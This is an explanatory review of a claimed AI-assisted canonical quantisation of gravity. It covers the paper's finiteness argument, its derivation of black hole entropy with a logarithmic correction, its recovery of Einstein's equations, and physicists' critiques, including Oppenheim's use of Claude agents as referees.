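The area values also seem to depend on a choice made at the start. Chandrasekaran builds his Hilbert space from a Gaussian state with an exactly definite area, which can be any positive number. Limiting the clock reading does not change the area of a state, so the starting area must appear on the final list if any of the starting state survives. A finite list cannot contain every positive number, so different starting areas must in general lead to different lists and inequivalent versions of the theory. Chandrasekaran left open whether different choices of the state ω are equivalent.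 If his finiteness argument is right, they cannot all be. The argument would then imply that the areas are discrete, but would not determine their values.

### Older reasons to expect a finite number

Many physicists expected a finite number long before this paper, because of black holes. If enough energy is packed into a region, it collapses into a black hole, and adding more energy makes the black hole larger than the region. This suggests that a region's entropy cannot exceed that of a black hole that just fills it. Willy Fischler and Leonard Susskind proposed a version of this limit for cosmology in 1998, and Raphael Bousso generalised it the following year as the covariant entropy bound. For a causal diamond, the bound says that the entropy is at most A/(4Għ), the quantity called s above. Chandrasekaran cites the bound as a reason to expect that the corner's area limits the number of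 states, but does not use it in the proof.

Finite entropy doesn't by itself imply finitely many states, since a type II algebra allows the first without the second. Banks (2025), in *Finite Entropy Implies Finite Dimension in Quantum Gravity*, argues that the implication does hold in quantum gravity. In 2022, Chandrasekaran and his co-authors proposed describing de Sitter space by a type II algebra, but Banks sees no benefit in doing so.

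Banks works in AdS/CFT. He assumes that a small region of the interior behaves like flat space and is a subsystem of a larger diamond, and that a black hole filling the larger diamond sets the maximum number of states. In the equivalent theory on the boundary, such a black hole is a hot state on a sphere. Banks then assumes that one can calculate this state's properties to any desired precision on a lattice with finitely many states at each site. A lattice on a sphere has finitely many sites, so the total number of states is finite. He acknowledges that the lattice assumption is a conjecture and says that proving it would settle the issue.

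Banks's argument might not settle the question completely. A single oscillator has infinitely many energy levels, but one can calculate its properties at a fixed temperature to any precision with finitely many of them, by leaving out the highest ones. Banks's argument similarly supports the claim that a finite model is good enough for any measurement, which is weaker than the claim that the exact number of states is finite. His setting is also far from Chandrasekaran's. Banks relies on supersymmetric models derived from string theory, with at least six large dimensions in the flat-space limit, whereas Chandrasekaran treats pure gravity in four dimensions.

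Banks also questions whether ordinary fields could account for most of a diamond's states. Some states of a quantum field in a diamond would collapse into a black hole larger than the diamond. Without them, the field's entropy grows only as s^(3/4) in four dimensions. For s = 10⁸⁷ that is about 10⁶⁵, so nearly all of the entropy must come from something else. In Chandrasekaran's theory, the only candidates are strongly interacting gravitational waves and the edge modes at the corner.

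In *Hilbert Bundles and Holographic Space–Time Models* (2025), Banks postulates that a diamond with a large area has a Hilbert space of finite dimension, roughly e^s. The spacetime metric follows from how these dimensions vary from one diamond to the next. In this approach, Einstein's equations are like the equations of fluid flow, which hold for water whatever its molecules are doing. Banks argues that one should not quantise such equations far from the lowest-energy state, just as one would not look for water molecules by quantising the flow of a river. Chandrasekaran does quantise the full nonlinear equations, which produces infinitely many states, and must then explain why these reduce to a finite number.

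## How does the paper obtain the black hole entropy formula?

Chandrasekaran gives each state of a causal diamond a weight that depends on the area A of its corner, and calculates the entropy of the resulting mixture. The entropy is A/(4Għ) plus a small correction, provided that the number of states grows with area at one particular rate. He takes that rate from assumptions and from the known low-energy behaviour of general relativity, and doesn't count the microstates, which would be necessary to establish it.

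### A local definition of a black hole

An event horizon is the boundary of the region from which light never escapes, so its position depends on everything that happens later. If a thin spherical shell of light with the mass of the Sun collapses, the space inside stays flat and empty until the shell arrives. But the event horizon starts at the centre about 10 microseconds before the shell shrinks to a radius of 3 kilometres, and an observer there would notice nothing.

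A theory of what lies inside a surface can't select interior states by whether the surface lies on an event horizon, because that isn't a property of those states. The same interior can be joined to different exteriors, and in some of them matter that falls in later traps light that would otherwise have escaped.

Chandrasekaran instead requires the corner to be a marginally trapped surface. If a sphere in empty space emits a flash of light, the outgoing light forms a growing sphere and the ingoing light forms a shrinking one. Inside a black hole, both shrink. On a marginally trapped surface, the area of the outgoing flash is momentarily constant while the area of the ingoing flash shrinks. One can check this at the surface itself. For an unchanging Schwarzschild black hole, any spherical cross-section of the event horizon has this property, so the corner's area equals the horizon area.

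The states are those inside the corner. Light rays run inwards from the corner and reach a cap before the singularity. Chandrasekaran imposes the marginal condition on the classical Schwarzschild background, but the trace he uses for the entropy has no corresponding condition on the quantum states, only the limit on the clock reading.

### The weight of a state

Replacing the rapidity η in the corner's boost operator, exp(iηÂ/(8πGħ)), by an imaginary number iθ turns the operator into

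exp(−θÂ/(8πGħ))

which no longer preserves probability but suppresses states of large area. Geometrically, a boost mixes time with one direction of space, and when time is imaginary as well, the mixing becomes an ordinary rotation through the angle θ.

Chandrasekaran takes the future half of the diamond, from the corner to the cap, and joins it at the cap to its own reflection in time. On each half he continues the boost to θ = π, which contributes a factor of exp(−A/(8Għ)). Evolution from the corner to the cap occurs once forwards and once backwards, and cancels. The two half turns make a full turn, so a state with corner area A has the weight

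exp(−A/(4Għ)) = exp(−s)

Ordinary quantum field theory gives a good reason to choose a full turn. The vacuum looks thermal to an accelerating observer who sees only one side of a surface, and a boost through an imaginary angle of 2π produces exactly that thermal weight. Any other angle would leave a sharp point at the corner, like the tip of a paper cone. But this reasoning is about fields near a smooth surface, and the paper uses the weight for every state in the diamond's Hilbert space, including any that don't resemble a smooth spacetime. The weight is also the same at the corner of any causal diamond, so it isn't specific to black holes.

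Dividing the weights by their sum, the trace Z, gives a density matrix ρ = exp(−ŝ)/Z. Its von Neumann entropy, −Tr(ρ ln ρ), is the standard measure of how mixed a quantum state is. Since ln ρ = −ŝ − ln Z, it equals

S = ⟨A⟩/(4Għ) + ln Z

where ⟨A⟩ is the average area. This step is an exact derivation, given a finite trace, which he assumes. The first term already looks like the Bekenstein-Hawking formula, but the same identity holds in any thermal system, where the entropy is the average energy divided by the temperature, plus ln Z. The formula for black holes follows only if ln Z is small compared with the first term, and that depends on how many states there are at each area.

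An invented spectrum shows how much depends on this. Let s run continuously from 0 to 100, with the number of states per unit of s growing exponentially at one of three rates:

| Number of states grows as | Average s | ln Z | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| exp(s/2) | 2 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| exp(s) | 50 | 4.6 | 54.6 |
| exp(2s) | 99 | 100 | 199 |

All three systems have the same weights and satisfy the same identity, but the entropy matches the Bekenstein-Hawking value for a large area only if the number of states grows as exp(s). With too few states, the weights favour tiny areas, so the average stays near 2 however high the maximum is. The entropy is twice the Bekenstein-Hawking value when there are too many states.

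### Why the correction is only logarithmic

Chandrasekaran studies how Z changes as he raises the maximum clock reading, ℓ. Let q be the average reading divided by the maximum. If q settles down to a value between 0 and 1 for large diamonds, then Z grows approximately as a power of ℓ:

Z ∝ ℓ^(q/(1−q))

For example, if Z grows as ℓ², the average reading is two thirds of the maximum. Because s is proportional to the square of the length, the entropy becomes

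S ≈ ⟨s⟩ + [q/(2(1−q))] ln⟨s⟩

To keep q below 1, he assumes that the average time delay, the extra clock reading that shear causes at a given area, becomes negligible compared with the horizon radius r_h as the black hole grows. The inside of a perfectly spherical Schwarzschild black hole has no shear, and the clock there reads (1 − ε)r_h. His reason for the assumption is that the classical part of the delay vanishes when one expands around the Schwarzschild solution. That is a reasonable estimate for states close to a smooth black hole, but it does not establish what happens in a typical one of the roughly exp(10⁷⁷) states of a solar-mass black hole. The short waves that his clock operator does not subtract could also make the delay infinite.

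The derivation depends more on a second assumption, that the ratio ℓ/r_h stays fixed at some value above 1 − ε while the black hole grows. But r_h comes from the average area in the state ρ, which the spectrum determines once ℓ is given, so he can't choose the ratio freely. If the number of states grew as exp(s/2), r_h would remain near the Planck length and the ratio would increase without limit. If it grew as exp(2s), the average area would approach the maximum and the ratio would fall towards 1 − ε. A fixed ratio between these extremes therefore requires the number of states to grow essentially as exp(s), the rate the entropy formula needs.

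An appendix to the paper shows where this growth comes from at one loop. Chandrasekaran finds that focusing limits the number of graviton states at a given area to roughly exp(s^(3/4)). This is the same rate that Banks gives for ordinary fields, and it is far too slow to account for the entropy. The leading entropy comes from a separate factor of exp(s), which is derived from the classical action of a small disc perpendicular to the corner, in imaginary time, and not from a list of quantum states. He cites Carlip and Teitelboim for this factor.

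### The coefficient of the logarithm

The logarithm comes from gravitons, which contribute at every wavelength between the Planck length and the size of the black hole. Each doubling of the wavelength contributes the same amount, so the total is proportional to the number of doublings, which is about 127 for a solar-mass black hole.

Two numbers determine the contribution. One is 53/45, which measures how strongly graviton fluctuations respond to curvature, and for which Chandrasekaran relies on published work. The other is an integral of the squared curvature, equal to 64π². He finds it by varying the total angle around the corner, which leaves 8π times the integral of the corner's own curvature. That integral is also 8π for any surface with the topology of a sphere. Together they give

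(53/45) × 64π²/(16π²) = 212/45

as the coefficient of the logarithm of the radius, and half of this, 106/45, as the coefficient of the logarithm of the area.

He then converts this into a value for q. The 106/45 applies to black holes with areas in a narrow range. Adding up the ranges to get the full trace raises the power of s by 1/2, so

q/(2(1−q)) = 106/45 + 1/2 = 257/90, and hence q = 257/302 ≈ 0.851

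The quantity q is defined as an average clock reading. He calculates the coefficient from the gravitons and deduces the average reading from that, rather than from the clock's behaviour.

The state ρ is not a black hole of definite mass. With this value of q, the chance that the area is less than half the maximum is about 14%, and the standard deviation of the area is about 27% of its average. To compare with earlier work, he needs the number of states per unit of mass. Since s = 4πGM²/ħ, a small step in mass corresponds to a step in s proportional to √s, and this conversion removes the 1/2 again:

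257/90 − 1/2 = 106/45

### Comparing it with the earlier result

Sen (2012) found this coefficient in *Logarithmic Corrections to Schwarzschild and Other Non-extremal Black Hole Entropy*. The calculation uses imaginary time throughout and places a black hole in a box, in equilibrium with the radiation around it. To remove the radiation's entropy, Sen subtracts the result for a smaller black hole in a proportionally smaller box, where the radiation contributes the same amount.

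Sen writes the correction for pure gravity as (212/45) ln a, where a is the linear size of the black hole. Because the area A is proportional to a², this equals (106/45) ln A, as Chandrasekaran states. This coefficient applies at fixed mass with all angular momenta included. It drops to 167/90 if the angular momentum along one axis is fixed, and to 77/90 if only states with no rotation are counted. The paper uses the correct version for its comparison.

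For a black hole of one solar mass, the correction adds about 418 to an entropy of about 10⁷⁷. It multiplies the number of states by roughly 10¹⁸¹, but no conceivable measurement of the entropy could detect it.

The agreement is not independent evidence for the theory, because both calculations start from the same two numbers. Sen's graviton coefficient is 424/360, which is 53/45. The curvature integral is also the same, although he evaluates it over the whole region outside the horizon. In units with G = 1, the squared curvature is 48M²/r⁶ and imaginary time repeats after 8πM, so the integral is

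8πM ∫ 4πr² (48M²/r⁶) dr = 64π², from r = 2M to infinity

The mass cancels because this integral depends only on the topology for a vacuum solution. Finding the same value at the corner is a check on the geometry. The technique of varying the angle around a horizon is also older than either paper, and Sen credits it to Sergey Solodukhin, Dmitri Fursaev and others.

Even the 1/2 depends on the width of the range of s over which Chandrasekaran evaluates the trace. He uses a width of √(2s), which corresponds to about 0.2 Planck masses for a black hole of any size, so he is already working at nearly fixed mass, as Sen does. If he had used a width that did not grow with s, the same steps would have given 106/45 + 1/2. His choice is sensible because it matches the quantity he wants to compare, but the clock and the new Hilbert space do not contribute to the number.

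Many other theories would also have given the same result. Sen argues that the coefficient depends only on which massless particles exist and how they interact with gravity at low energies. Each massless scalar field adds 2 to the 424, and each field like the photon's subtracts 26. A world with photons as well as gravitons would therefore have a coefficient of 199/90, and the correction for a solar-mass black hole would be 392 instead of 418. Heavy particles do not affect the coefficient. Two-loop effects are smaller by the square of the ratio of the Planck length to the black hole's size, which is about 10⁻⁷⁷ for a solar mass. So the infinities that ruin the ordinary series at high energy are irrelevant here, as is whatever a nonperturbative theory replaces them with.

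### Does the paper count microstates?

Oppenheim's first of three quick checks for any proposed theory of quantum gravity is whether it counts microstates, and he says the paper's theory fails this check. He thinks the paper reuses an older argument based on analytic continuation, which replaces a real quantity, such as rapidity, with an imaginary one.

Chandrasekaran uses the trace to estimate that there are about exp(s) states up to a given area. The probability in ρ is spread over a wide range of areas, and each state has weight exp(−s). These weights add up to Z, which grows only as a power of s, so there must be about exp(s) states. The inference is valid, but it starts with a small ln Z and derives the number of states from it. A direct count would find the allowed areas and the number of states at each, then add up the weights to determine whether ln Z is small.

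To do it the other way round, he would have needed a formula for the allowed areas and a definite choice of the state ω. Oppenheim is therefore right that the count is missing. Oppenheim is also right about the continuation, because the weight exp(−s) and the compensating factor exp(s) both come from rotations in imaginary time.

The construction adds to the older argument by Gary Gibbons and Stephen Hawking, who derived the entropy in 1977 from a black hole solution in imaginary time. The horizon is smooth only if imaginary time repeats after 8πGM, which fixes the temperature. The classical action then gives ln Z = −4πGM²/ħ, and adding the energy divided by the temperature, 8πGM²/ħ, gives 4πGM²/ħ, the Bekenstein-Hawking value. Their approach has no Hilbert space, so one has to assume that Z is a sum over quantum states. Chandrasekaran starts with a Hilbert space, so his entropy is by definition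 that of a density matrix. He also doesn't need the black hole to be in equilibrium with radiation outside it, and can place the corner on a marginally trapped surface inside the event horizon of a collapsing star's black hole. But these advantages depend on the trace being finite, and the size of the entropy still comes from the same kind of imaginary-time action.

### What other derivations put at risk

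Strominger and Vafa's string theory calculation of 1996 shows what a count can achieve. They considered black holes that carry several kinds of charge and have the smallest mass those charges allow, which makes their temperature zero. When the strings interact only weakly, the same charges belong to a collection of D-branes, surfaces on which strings can end, and there is no black hole. One can count the states of this collection directly. Supersymmetry, a symmetry between the two basic types of particle, protects the count as the interaction becomes stronger and the collection turns into a black hole. In a standard version, with whole-number charges Q₁ and Q₅ and n units of momentum around a small circle, the logarithm of the number of states is

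2π √(Q₁Q₅n)

for large charges. A separate calculation of the horizon area from the gravitational solution gives the same value for A/(4Għ). The horizon area does not enter the count, so the two could have disagreed.

The gravitational calculation and the count of states also agree on the logarithmic term. Both give zero for one class of four-dimensional black holes in string theory, and −4 ln A for another class with more supersymmetry. These matches are Sen's main reason for trusting the gravitational method for a Schwarzschild black hole, for which string theorists have no exact count. The 106/45 that Chandrasekaran reproduces is therefore a prediction that no one has confirmed by counting states.

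Loop quantum gravity does offer a way to count the states of a Schwarzschild black hole. In this theory, the horizon gets its area from the points where the lines of a quantum network pierce it, and physicists count the possible arrangements. The resulting entropy is proportional to the area. Its coefficient depends on a free constant, the Immirzi parameter, which physicists can choose to give the required 1/4.

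The logarithmic correction is harder to adjust. For black holes without rotation, the loop quantum gravity calculation that Sen examines gives a correction of −(3/2) ln A for states per unit of area, which becomes −ln A for states per unit of mass. The gravitational calculation for the same states gives +(77/90) ln A. For a solar-mass black hole, the corrections are about −177 and +152. Sen points out that the graviton loop's contribution seems to be missing from the loop quantum gravity result, perhaps because recovering ordinary gravity from that theory at large distances is so difficult.

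All of these approaches give A/(4Għ), so the leading formula does little to distinguish between them. The logarithmic term can do so only when a theory's own states determine its coefficient, as they do in the string and loop calculations. Chandrasekaran's coefficient comes from the low-energy theory he compares it with. To test his proposal in the same way, he would need to calculate the allowed corner areas and the number of states at each, then check whether the sum of their weights grows with the power that 106/45 requires.

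## How does it recover Einstein's equations?

Chandrasekaran starts with a quantum state that closely resembles one classical geometry and argues that its average metric obeys Einstein's equations, apart from a small correction due to graviton fluctuations. The argument works to first order in ħ and assumes that the state stays close to a classical geometry as it evolves. Because he quantised Einstein's action, this tests whether the quantum theory still contains general relativity, but it doesn't explain where the equations come from.

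### The classical solution

The initial state is a coherent state, a Gaussian wavefunction centred on the positions and momenta of a chosen smooth geometry. The spread of each variable is proportional to √ħ, so the state narrows onto that geometry as ħ goes to zero. In nature ħ is fixed, so the limit represents a region that is much larger than the Planck length and only weakly curved on that scale.

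In quantum mechanics, the commutator of an observable with the Hamiltonian determines how the observable changes over time. With Weyl ordering, this commutator equals iħ times the classical Poisson bracket, up to a relative correction of order ħ². In a narrow state, the averages therefore follow a classical path.

To show that this path is a solution of general relativity, Chandrasekaran uses his rule that shifting the fields in the interior leaves the source operators unchanged. If a small shift changes the action by δI, the rule implies

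⟨δI⟩ = 0

where the brackets denote an average in the quantum state. When the state is narrow, this average is almost the same as δI evaluated on the average fields. The action is then stationary there, which for his action means

R_μν − ½ R g_μν + Λ g_μν = 0

These are the full nonlinear vacuum equations, so they cover black holes and strong gravitational waves as well as weak ones. Where two diamonds join at a cap, their solutions match and form a single spacetime. A clock in that spacetime measures ordinary proper time.

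### Gravitons as a source of gravity

At the next order, the spread of the state matters. Einstein's equations are nonlinear, so the average of several solutions is usually not a solution. The same thing happens with a parabola. The points (0.9, 0.81) and (1.1, 1.21) both lie on the curve y = x², but their midpoint, (1, 1.01), lies above it by 0.01, which is the variance of the two x values.

In the gravitational case, each set of initial data near the centre of the Gaussian gives an exact solution of Einstein's equations. Quantum corrections to the time evolution begin only at order ħ², so to first order in ħ one can let each solution evolve classically and average the results. The average metric ḡ then satisfies the semiclassical Einstein equations:

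R_μν[ḡ] − ½ ḡ_μν R[ḡ] + Λ ḡ_μν = −⟨E⁽²⁾_μν[h, h]⟩ + O(ħ²)

The left-hand side is the usual Einstein expression, calculated for the average metric. On the right, h is a fluctuation of the metric around the classical solution, and E⁽²⁾ is the part of the Einstein expression that is quadratic in h. The brackets denote its average over the quantum state, and O(ħ²) stands for the terms left out.

The quadratic term takes the place that 8πG T_μν has when matter is present, so gravitons curve spacetime much as matter does. Physicists call this effect back-reaction. It occurs even if h averages to zero, because h² does not. Chandrasekaran also checks that the quadratic term is conserved, as any source in Einstein's equations must be. When he solves for the resulting change in the metric, he finds that the change at each event depends only on fluctuations in that event's causal past.

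The boundary frame that defines each location fluctuates too, which affects the average just as shaking a thermometer changes its average reading if the temperature varies nonlinearly with position. Chandrasekaran includes the frame's displacements in the average metric. A solution seen from a displaced frame is still a solution, so the equation keeps its form.

He obtains the same equation in an appendix by integrating over small fluctuations around a classical solution. Up to a constant, the result is

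W = I + (iħ/2) Tr ln K − iħ ln μ

Here I is the classical action, K contains its second derivatives with respect to the fluctuations, and μ is the weight of each configuration in the integral once the constraints are solved. In this calculation, his reduced theory agrees with the standard treatment at one loop. He runs time forwards and then back to the start, which gives averages in a chosen initial state rather than amplitudes between an initial and a final state.

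The equation doesn't yet give a number for the back-reaction. Its right-hand side contains products of fields at the same point, which are infinite in ordinary field theory. Chandrasekaran keeps them finite by averaging the fields over small regions of fixed size d. Fluctuations with wavelengths close to d then contribute roughly ℓ_P²/d⁴, where ℓ_P is the Planck length. If d is less than about 0.04 millimetres, this contribution is larger than the observed cosmological constant, about 10⁻⁵² per square metre. Physicists usually subtract the vacuum contribution and renormalise constants such as Λ and G. Chandrasekaran makes a similar subtraction for the shear near a corner, but not in his general derivation of the semiclassical equations.

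### Why this is a consistency test

The construction includes Einstein's equations in two places before it recovers them. They follow from the action, and the reduced phase space contains only data from spacetimes that already satisfy R_μν = Λg_μν.

An argument that Ted Jacobson published in 1995 shows what it would mean to derive the equations from something else. Jacobson starts with thermodynamics. Near any event, an observer with acceleration a sees a horizon, a surface of light rays that hides part of spacetime from view. Quantum field theory gives the horizon a temperature of ħa/(2π), in units with c and Boltzmann's constant equal to 1. Jacobson assumes that the horizon also has an entropy of one quarter of its area divided by Għ, and that heat δQ flowing across it obeys the ordinary relation δQ = T dS. Substituting the temperature and entropy gives

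δQ = (ħa/2π) × δA/(4Għ) = a δA/(8πG)

The heat is the energy that matter carries across the horizon. The change in area follows from the focusing equation, which relates it to the curvature along the light rays. For every light-ray direction k, the relation therefore becomes

R_μν k^μ k^ν = 8πG T_μν k^μ k^ν

Together with conservation of energy, this implies Einstein's equations, with Λ as an undetermined constant.

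Chandrasekaran uses the same focusing equation for his clock, but he first removes the curvature term using the vacuum Einstein equations. Jacobson keeps that term and solves for it. He assumes the entropy formula and derives Einstein's equations, whereas Chandrasekaran starts from the equations and tries to derive the entropy. Jacobson's argument doesn't supply a quantum theory, but it suggests that Einstein's equations may resemble the equation of state of a gas, much as Banks compares them to the equations of fluid flow.

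### Why a quantum theory can fail the test

A simple example shows how a quantum theory can lose its classical limit. Suppose a particle of mass m can only hop between points a distance d apart. The simplest quantum theory of its motion gives a velocity of

(ħ/md) sin(pd/ħ)

instead of p/m. When pd/ħ is 0.1, the particle moves 0.17% too slowly, which might go unnoticed. When pd/ħ is π, it doesn't move at all. The classical law is a good approximation only for states that vary slowly from one point to the next, and one has to show that such states exist and stay that way.

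Loop quantum gravity has a much harder version of this problem. Its basic operators describe how a frame turns when carried along a finite path, and it has no operator for the connection at a single point. Researchers therefore have to rewrite the constraint that governs the dynamics in terms of small loops, and there are several ways to do this. They have not solved the constraint for general states, and Oppenheim calls the classical limit the approach's main open problem, although loop quantum gravity is the most developed theory of its type.

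Chandrasekaran avoids much of this difficulty by solving the constraints classically and describing the gravitational waves with ordinary continuous variables, whose commutators have the right classical limit by construction. But his Gaussian states give the corner an exactly definite total area, which leaves its rapidity completely uncertain. A state must combine many areas to resemble a classical geometry in both area and rapidity.

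The uncertainty principle allows this. For a corner one metre in radius, the rapidity could be uncertain by only 10⁻³⁰ and the area by only about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ square metres. But Chandrasekaran does not construct such a state when he takes the classical limit.

### Oppenheim's objection to the limit

Oppenheim objects that the paper never constructs its Hamiltonian operator. This objection applies directly to the step in which averages follow a classical path, because that step uses commutators with the operator.

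The rule about shifting fields is a partial answer, because stating it doesn't require a Hamiltonian. It gives ⟨δI⟩ = 0 in any state regular enough for the average to make sense. But an averaged equation of motion doesn't by itself produce classical behaviour. For example, if a particle feels a force of −x³ and is equally likely to be at x = 1 or x = 3, the average force is −14, but the force at its average position, x = 2, is −8. The two agree closely only if the particle's position has a small spread.

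The argument therefore requires a narrow state to stay narrow, which depends on the dynamics. Chandrasekaran limits the result to times when the state remains localised. In an unstable system, that may not be long. If small differences grow by a factor of e in each interval of time, a relative spread of 10⁻³⁵ becomes as large as the quantity itself after about 80 intervals.

Even without the operator, the one-loop calculation shows that any Hamiltonian with the right leading commutators would give the semiclassical equations for as long as the state remained narrow. This follows because the averaging argument needs only classical solutions and a narrow Gaussian spread of initial data, and the calculation in the appendix agrees with ordinary perturbation theory. The calculation doesn't establish whether the theory at finite G has such a Hamiltonian. Oppenheim's objection therefore correctly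 challenges the claim that these equations are the low-energy limit of the full theory, but it doesn't cast doubt on the equations themselves, which physicists can also obtain from perturbation theory.

### What the theory covers

The theory contains no matter in four dimensions. Its classical limit can still describe the empty space around the Sun, including how starlight bends there, given the gravitational field on a surface enclosing the Sun.

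A result by Husain and Javed (2025) suggests that adding matter to Chandrasekaran's theory would require quantising matter and gravity together, rather than just putting matter's average energy on the right-hand side of the equations. In *Anomaly in canonical semiclassical gravity*, they examined a version of general relativity in which gravity stays classical and the constraints contain averages over quantum matter. They found that the Poisson brackets of these constraints are no longer combinations of the same constraints, which makes the theory inconsistent. Their result doesn't apply to Chandrasekaran's existing equation, because his theory has no matter and he solves the constraints before taking averages.

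Newton's constant G and the cosmological constant are inputs, so the theory does not explain their values. The semiclassical derivation stops at one loop, but in ordinary perturbation theory for pure gravity, an unknown constant first appears at two loops. A complete theory at finite G should determine that constant, but Chandrasekaran does not calculate it.

He makes no new prediction that an experiment could test. His one-loop corrections are the same as those of the existing low-energy theory, and at a distance of one metre they change gravitational effects by about one part in 10⁷⁰.

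## How have physicists received it, and how can it be checked?

Most physicists who have commented publicly think the paper doesn't establish a quantum theory of gravity, though some regard it as serious work. They formed their views quickly and gave them in blog posts, social media posts and remarks to journalists. Nobody seems to have published a line-by-line check of the 83 pages.

### The first days

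Altman and Brockman shared the paper soon after it appeared on 25 November, but Altman may have later deleted his post. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University and a longstanding critic of hype in theoretical physics, reported in an update to his blog post *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that Altman was posting about an OpenAI model and quantum gravity. In a second update, he wrote that Altman had deleted the post. Woit doesn't name the paper there, but the timing fits this one.

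Some of the coverage oversold the result. In Spain, Qué! reported in *Un investigador de OpenAI dice haber unificado la física cuántica* (2026) that a 54-page paper claimed to have unified relativity and quantum physics, but Chandrasekaran only "proposes" a quantisation of gravity without matter. 凤凰网 described Chandrasekaran's and Sen's calculations of the logarithmic correction as completely unrelated routes to the same number, although both start from the same two inputs. Faisal was more careful, and pointed out that recovering known formulas checks internal consistency but is not independent verification. He also wrote that no outside physicist had published an assessment by the afternoon of Thursday 26 November, but Oppenheim published his that day.

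Business Insider collected several opinions on 27 November, and 张 (2026) summarised them in *AI辅助提出量子引力新框架引争议* for the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily. Woit saw no substantial progress for the field. Hontas Farmer, a theoretical astrophysicist at Chicago State University, said that some of the ideas overlap with existing research and that the paper makes no new testable predictions. Both of Farmer's points are correct, and Chandrasekaran cites much of the earlier work. Farmer was already sceptical of such projects and had published *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (Farmer, 2026) five days before the paper appeared.

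Nirmalya Kajuri, a theoretical physicist and science writer, gave the most favourable assessment. According to 张, Kajuri thinks that the paper doesn't solve the problem of quantum gravity but makes some progress in this line of research. The summary doesn't specify the progress. It could plausibly be the classical description of the diamond, since even Oppenheim considers that part sound. Kajuri also said that a similar paper would probably not have attracted this much attention before the rise of AI. That seems right, so the amount of coverage doesn't show how important physicists think the work is.

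In atdotde's *Quantum Gravity Solved?* (2026), a physics blogger skimmed the paper and then questioned Claude, Anthropic's AI model, about it. The blogger first asked where the causal diamonds come from, since one needs a metric to know where light goes and this theory has no fixed metric. Claude replied that every classical solution has its own light cones. The variables are therefore pairs, each consisting of a metric and a boundary placed in it, and only pairs whose boundary is made of light rays count. This is a good answer for the classical theory, but it is incomplete for the quantum theory, whose wavefunctions also cover data for which the light rays cross too early. The blogger concluded that important issues remain before anyone can declare victory.

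The same exchange contains the nearest thing to a comment from Chandrasekaran. Claude's summary, which atdotde reproduces, cites the Brazilian magazine Exame for his account of his role: he chose the question, set the physical assumptions and judged the answers. If this third-hand account is accurate, he, not GPT-6 Astra, is responsible for the assumptions that critics object to.

He does not appear to have answered the critics in public or posted a revised version by 6 December. By then the criticism had spread well beyond physics. Wicho (2026), a non-physicist who writes for a Spanish technology blog, had correctly identified the unproved assumption that a certain sum is finite, in *A pesar de lo que digan Venkatesa Chandrasekaran y GPT-6 Astra*. Campos Ortiz (2026) put Oppenheim's verdict that the claim is false in the headline of *Jonathan Oppenheim, experto en gravedad cuántica, advierte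 sobre el supuesto avance*.

### Penington's objection

Geoff Penington of the University of California, Berkeley, one of Chandrasekaran's co-authors in 2022, raised an objection that bears directly on the claim to have a theory at finite G. 凤凰网 reports that he could find no part of the basic construction that wouldn't work equally well for a nonrenormalisable scalar field theory. He added that such a theory doesn't exist as a quantum theory in continuous spacetime.

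A scalar field has a single number at each point, like temperature. In five or more spacetime dimensions, the strength of its simplest self-interaction has units of length to some power, as Newton's constant does, so its perturbation series fails for the same reason gravity's does. In the early 1980s, Michael Aizenman and Jürg Fröhlich studied this theory on a grid of points and proved, without using the series, that the interaction disappears as the grid spacing shrinks to zero, leaving particles that pass through one another.

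One can still write down position and momentum pairs for this field, give each a Gaussian wavefunction and define observables by their response to sources. If these steps work for an interacting theory that doesn't exist, carrying them out for gravity can't show that the gravitational theory exists. The paper's arguments support Penington on this point, because neither the type I algebra nor the convergence of sums over intermediate states depends on anything specific to gravity.

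Chandrasekaran could reply that a scalar field has no focusing equation, and so no counterpart to the clock's limit on a diamond's area. But he uses that limit only when he counts the states, after the basic construction is complete, and the count also assumes a finite trace. Penington's objection doesn't rule out a quantum theory of general relativity, since a theory may be consistent even if its perturbation series fails. But Chandrasekaran needs to show where gravity behaves better than the scalar field.

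### Oppenheim's 21 obstacles

Oppenheim, a professor at University College London, wrote the most detailed public criticism. He read through the paper and then set a group of Claude agents to work as referees. They first listed the known obstacles to canonical quantisation, the method of turning a classical theory's variables into operators, from the research literature. Then they checked whether the paper makes progress on each one. They found 21 obstacles, and by their assessment the paper

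- solves one, a minor one, by a standard trick
- sidesteps seven
- assumes its way past six
- does not mention the other seven.

Oppenheim acknowledges the irony of using Anthropic's model to referee work done with OpenAI's, and links to the agents' output so others can check it. He says he knows the subject well enough to be confident in the overall conclusion, but he has not checked every detail of the agents' work.

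张 reports that the agents found more than ten problems in the paper. These may be the 13 obstacles that the paper assumes away or omits, which would make them unsolved difficulties rather than errors. The totals also depend on how one divides up the difficulties, since the problem of time could count as one obstacle or several. "Sidesteps" is ambiguous too, because solving the constraints before quantising is a legitimate way to avoid some difficulties if the resulting theory is the right one. One solved obstacle out of 21 shows that the theory is incomplete, but comparing it with its rivals would require the same agents to grade loop quantum gravity or string theory against suitable lists. A second run would show whether the agents put the obstacles in the same categories again.

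Oppenheim also has his own theory, called postquantum gravity, in which spacetime stays classical but evolves partly at random, which allows it to interact consistently with quantum matter. He therefore objects to any attempt to quantise general relativity. He says this does physics backwards, because nature does not start with a classical theory that is then quantised. That general objection would apply equally to loop quantum gravity, and physicists did develop a successful quantum theory of electromagnetism by quantising the classical one. His specific objections do not depend on this argument.

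Most of his specific criticisms are correct. He is right that the paper assumes a finite trace, does not count microstates and gives no Hamiltonian, and he is partly right about diffeomorphism invariance. He overstates his case only on the constraints, which the paper does check to a limited extent.

### What a computer can check

Oppenheim remarked that physics has nothing like Lean, a language for checking proofs. According to 凤凰网, an OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon made a similar point, saying that only part of theoretical physics can be verified formally and that no proof in a paper can establish that a theory describes nature.

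A Lean file contains definitions, a statement with all its assumptions, and a proof. The computer checks that the proof derives the statement from the assumptions. People still have to check that the definitions mean what they should and that the statement is the one they wanted to prove.

A dispute over another OpenAI result shows how much this second task matters. On 26 October, the company announced a proof that Yang-Mills theory exists. This theory describes the gluons of the strong force without quarks. The proof was complete in Lean, and a group of theorists led by David Gross then checked whether the Lean definitions matched the ordinary-language claims. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock* and earlier posts, Woit objects to what the company said the theorem meant. OpenAI had presented it as part of a Millennium Prize problem, but under the official description of that problem, "weak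 existence" doesn't count unless properties of the resulting theory are also proved.

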